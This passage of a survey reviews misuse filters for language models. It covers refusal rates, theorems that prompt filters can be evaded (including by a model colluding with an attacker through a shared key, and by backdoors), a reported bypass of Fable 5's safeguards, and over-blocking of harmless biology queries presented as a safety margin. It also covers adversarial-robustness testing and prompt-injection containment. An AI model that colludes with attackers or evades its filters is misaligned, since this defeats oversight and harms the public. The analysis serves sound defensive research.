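Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the improvement. Because dangerous requests are rare, most refusals probably affect harmless users. The refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase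 in refusals for questions about chemistry.

### A limit on filters much weaker than the model

Tests of a filter can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried, and a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for some models, such an attack must exist. The theorem covers filters that check each prompt before it reaches the model. The developers may query the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations, and it must run much faster than the model. It must also accept nearly all prompts from some source of harmless ones, since otherwise it could block everything.

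The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and an efficient way to generate prompts such that

- the generated prompts make the model produce harmful answers, and
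- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the harmless prompts.

A filter that accepts 99% of the harmless prompts must also accept about 99% of the harmful ones, because recognizing them takes more computation than the filter can perform. The oldest time-lock puzzle fails if large numbers are easy to factor, but newer ones rely on lattice problems instead.

The proof constructs a special model and does not show that any existing model has the same weakness. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, reply that an outside body may have to filter models it cannot inspect. Its method should therefore work for every model, and one counterexample is enough to show that it does not. This is a good argument against a universal external filter. It has less force against a company that filters its own model, because the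 company can inspect that model and its filter has to work only for that one.

"Much faster" also has a specific meaning. If a puzzle takes t steps to solve, the usual definition guarantees only that solvers limited to about t^ε steps will fail, for some ε between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is 1/2, the guarantee covers filters limited to a million steps. It does not cover a filter that uses 1% of the model's steps, which is ten billion. Some puzzles may be harder to solve quickly than the definition requires, but the theorem alone does not support Ball and colleagues' conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. They are right that many filters are much smaller than the models they guard. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

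A second theorem concerns filters that read both the prompt and the answer. It holds even for filters that use more computation than the model, but only where harm is very hard to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. A third theorem extends the limits to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them.

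The 2025 paper also proves stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no polynomial-time prompt filter can recognize the harmful prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as does the proof for the signature backdoor.

None of these theorems covers a filter with access to the model's internals, such as the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system. The probe uses the model's own computation without repeating it, so the gap in computing power that the first theorem relies on may disappear. This is a reason to prefer such filters, but no theorem guarantees that they work. The backdoor in random Fourier features shows that access to internals is not always enough. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to models' weights, which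 an outside body would need to use a probe.

### Filters and release decisions

Filters now affect which models the public can use. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations, and put Claude Fable 5, which has strong filters, on general sale. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this affects certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities.

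Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter's boundary then reaches only harmless or ambiguous material. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports early data showing that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Up to 5% of sessions therefore involved the weaker model, compared with 0.05% of queries in the earlier test, though a session can contain many queries.

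The margin was widest in biology, where the filter blocked almost every question at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, the company added more detailed exceptions to the constitution and retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

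One reported bypass had much larger consequences than the average error rate would suggest. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

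Anthropic has since proposed that the industry grade jailbreaks by severity, whereas a filter's error rate counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because other models could do the same work.

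Changes in the rules can also make a filter look more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the new version lets users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop attacks that exploit them. That part of the improvement does not show that the filter has become better at telling permitted requests from restricted ones.

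In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", he wrote in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause is separate from a six-week delay in the early training of the company's next model, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The quoted passage gives no block rate, false alarm rate or number of testing hours that would end the release pause.

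## Using worst-case results in deployment decisions

No theorem determines how much resistance to attack a classifier needs before someone can rely on it. Some researchers require a defence to withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Others ask whether an attack would cost the attacker more than it earns. A third group accepts that some attacks will succeed and tries to limit what attackers gain from them.

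### Testing against an informed attacker

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets the strictest standard. It starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography under which designers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except a small secret such as a key. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to work it out from queries. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

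The defender must state the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes, since otherwise nobody can refute a claim of robustness. The tester then designs attacks for that defence. Standard attacks are not enough, because researchers tuned them against older defences. Many standard attacks follow the classifier's gradient, which measures how its output responds to a small change in each part of the input. A defence can make these attacks fail by scrambling the gradient, without reducing the number of inputs that fool the classifier.

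Random testing is no substitute for worst-case analysis, because an attacker can search for failures that random tests are likely to miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

The record of published defences supports strict standards for robustness claims. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got past seven of the nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more by reading each paper for possible weaknesses and building an attack around them. They hold that only a strong test of this kind can support a claim of robustness, though they do not dismiss the ideas behind these defences.

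Such tests take skill and time, so many researchers instead run AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that RobustBench uses. AutoAttack needs no tuning, but it is not tailored to the defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, cites the 2019 guidance and then relies on AutoAttack.

Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on the size of a change to an input match real threats poorly, but they argue that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. If they are right, failing a test with small changes can disqualify a defence, but passing it is weak evidence of security.

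### The price of an attack

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers must make changes too small to notice, and found none. People who stream a boxing match illegally have to keep it watchable, but their viewers put up with obvious cropping. Spammers who hide an advertisement in an image create the image from scratch. Researchers often give the example of stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but a vandal can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning.

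They also tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its own limit on changes to the image. The defence failed every time when they altered the background freely but left the digit legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the classifier, caused an error after a median of six queries.

Many defences also increase errors on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this makes a system less secure, because an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored both their paper and the 2019 guidance, disagrees. He thinks that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks.

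Based on RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10, the 2018 defence makes fewer errors overall than the undefended network only if attackers supply more than 15% of the inputs. For the 2024 record holder, that threshold is 1.5%. The case for such defences has therefore become much stronger, provided that attackers make only the changes the benchmark permits.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do and found no incident involving gradients in a public database of AI failures. They then examined web pages from July 2022 that a commercial phishing detector had referred to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Most were unlike the detector's training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, put the number of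 deliberate evasions at 100. The tricks took little effort. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists 23 cases of blurred logos and 20 of cropping. It also records that other parts of the detection system still caught the sites.

This sample excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because they would never have reached the analysts, so more sophisticated attacks could have gone unseen. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

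Later work also shows that simple tricks are common. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that real phishing sites evade detectors by imitating harmless logos or leaving logos out, though some attack the detection process directly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a man who, according to US prosecutors, used wigs to get past a face recognition service in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that nobody has concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new cases.

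Lacking access to gradients may not hinder an attacker much. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can make random changes, keep the most successful and repeat. Gradients only help the attacker choose which changes to try first. The paper assumes that the random search would otherwise proceed much like its own attack, but does not measure how much longer it would take.

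The cost of an attack is also hard to measure. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* gives 70 queries as the minimum for a full solution. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, though the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted labour.

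### Learning from successful attacks

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009; journal version 2012), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues assume that attacks will continue and study how well a defender can do by learning from them. They proved that a defender who reacts in the right way does almost as well as one who planned the best fixed defence in advance, although security experts often dismiss reacting to attacks as chasing the last bug.

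In this model, an organization's system consists of states, such as "web server compromised", and steps that lead from one state to another. An attack is a path of steps from a fixed starting point, and the attacker earns a reward for each state it reaches. The defender divides a budget B among the steps. If the defender spends d on a step, the attacker can still use it, but at a cost of d/w, where w is larger for steps that are harder to defend.

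In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which steps the attacker used. The defender knows none of the steps at the start and never learns the rewards. After each attack, it multiplies the weight of every step on the path by a factor above 1 and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. The factor approaches 1 as attacks accumulate, which keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest attack.

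The attacker's profit is its reward minus its cost. Over T attacks on a system with E steps, its average profit exceeds what the same attacks would have earned against any fixed division of the budget by at most

B·√(ln E/(2T)) + B·(ln E + v)/T

where v is the average of 1/w. The bound holds for any sequence of attacks, including decoys meant to draw the budget away from a valuable target. An attacker facing the fixed division could always have chosen the same attacks, so the reactive defender also does nearly as well as a planner who knows the whole system but must commit to one plan.

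For 100 steps with w = 1, the excess per attack is at most 104% of the budget after ten attacks, 21% after 100, and 5.4% after 1,000. No fixed division could have cost the attacker more than 100% of the budget per attack, so the ten-attack bound guarantees nothing. Barth and colleagues also bound the attacker's return, which is its total reward divided by its total cost. If a single step leads out of the starting point in this example, their theorem guarantees a return within 10% of that against the best fixed division only after about 47,000 attacks.

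A reactive defender can do better than a planner who lacks information. Suppose an organization has 20 equally exposed systems and only one contains anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one spends a twentieth of the budget on it, so the attacker's return is 20 times what it would be if the whole budget protected that system. The reactive defender sees where the attacks go and moves the budget there.

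The theorem does not cover an attack that the organization could not survive, because the defender would have no later round in which to apply what it learned. It also assumes that the defender notices every attack and can move money and staff freely. Finally, it bounds the attacker's profit, which may be much smaller than the victim's loss, since someone who deletes a hospital's records, for example, may gain almost nothing.

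### Recovery, sharing and the cost of queries

The choice between these approaches depends first on whether the operator can recover from a failure. A bank that can reverse a fraudulent payment can tolerate the failure and learn from it. Nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once an attacker has them, so a misuse filter needs testing against informed attackers before release. Anthropic's decision to hold back new models until its filters improve fits this reasoning. Sommer and Paxson's advice to leave evasion until later suits systems whose operators can tolerate an occasional missed attack.

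An attack that would lose money for one attacker can be profitable when many attackers share it. Suppose a way past a filter costs $20,000 to find and earns $50 per use, so it breaks even after 400 uses. If one attacker uses it 50 times before the operator repairs the filter, the attack loses money. But if the finder sells the method to 100 others who each use it ten times before the repair, it earns $50,000 in total. An operator who estimates only what one attacker would gain will therefore underestimate the threat. A fast repair is also worth more when attackers share methods.

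How easily an attacker can query a classifier also varies greatly. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, which is little protection if an attacker can query it without restriction. By contrast, outsiders normally cannot see the verdicts of a network intrusion detector. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an anti-spam system at Facebook that delays its response and combines several layers, the first of which are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study a model alone when in practice it is part of a larger system.

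A working group at the 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning included Nicholas Carlini and two co-authors of the phishing study, David Freeman and Kevin Roundy. In the seminar's report, Biggio and colleagues write that the group saw the question in many practical cases as whether an outsider can succeed within a limited time or budget. The group favoured the number of queries as a common measure, but noted that the relevant figure depends on the attacker's goal. The average number of queries is appropriate for an attacker who must upload one particular film, but it overstates the protection against an attacker who can post any forbidden image.

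The group knew of no careful analysis of whether some defences fail against an attacker who knows how they work but are still hard for an outsider to beat. Without such evidence, an operator who relies on secrecy to keep attacks difficult is largely guessing that it will work.

### Automated attackers

The phishing study and the contest describe attacks from 2021 and 2022, which depended heavily on human expertise. Automation makes that expertise easier to obtain. Oleksii Starov of the security company Palo Alto Networks reports that attackers now use AI to automate their operations, and that phishing pages use a growing variety of lures and evasion techniques. His research showed that language models can assemble a phishing page in real time, which can defeat filters that inspect network traffic. He gives no figures in his summary, and a demonstration does not show how often criminals use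 the method.

Attackers still face obstacles when labour is cheaper. In the 2025 malware study, trying more candidate changes at each step made the attack more successful, but with diminishing returns. Limits on accounts may be a weaker obstacle, given the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

Reactive defenders who face automated attacks may also need to automate their response, because the bound of Barth and colleagues depends on how often the defender adjusts. Suppose attackers launch 1,000 attacks a day for 100 days against the system with 100 steps. A defender who adjusts once a day has had only 100 rounds, so the bound on the average excess is still 21% of the budget per attack. Adjusting after every attack lowers the bound to 0.5%.

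### Official guidance

In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately give no advice on whether to deploy a classifier. They also recommend no acceptable level of risk, because that level depends on the application. They warn that most defences lack proofs and that designing them is "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process".

Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have held up against evasion attacks: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour. All three trade some accuracy for robustness and require extra computation. They advise researchers to try to break their own defences, and to report accuracy and robustness together so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in the other.

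They wrongly call the supplier backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that no amount of computation could reveal them. The proofs show only that no efficient test can detect the backdoors.

Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before deployment cannot rule out every attack, but it can rule out enough of them that succeeding takes more effort than most attackers will make. They suggest that organizations may need measures beyond testing for high-stakes uses. Their examples concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Designers can assume that some of these attacks will succeed and divide the work among several models with different permissions, so that a model that reads untrusted text cannot also send private data or take other harmful actions.
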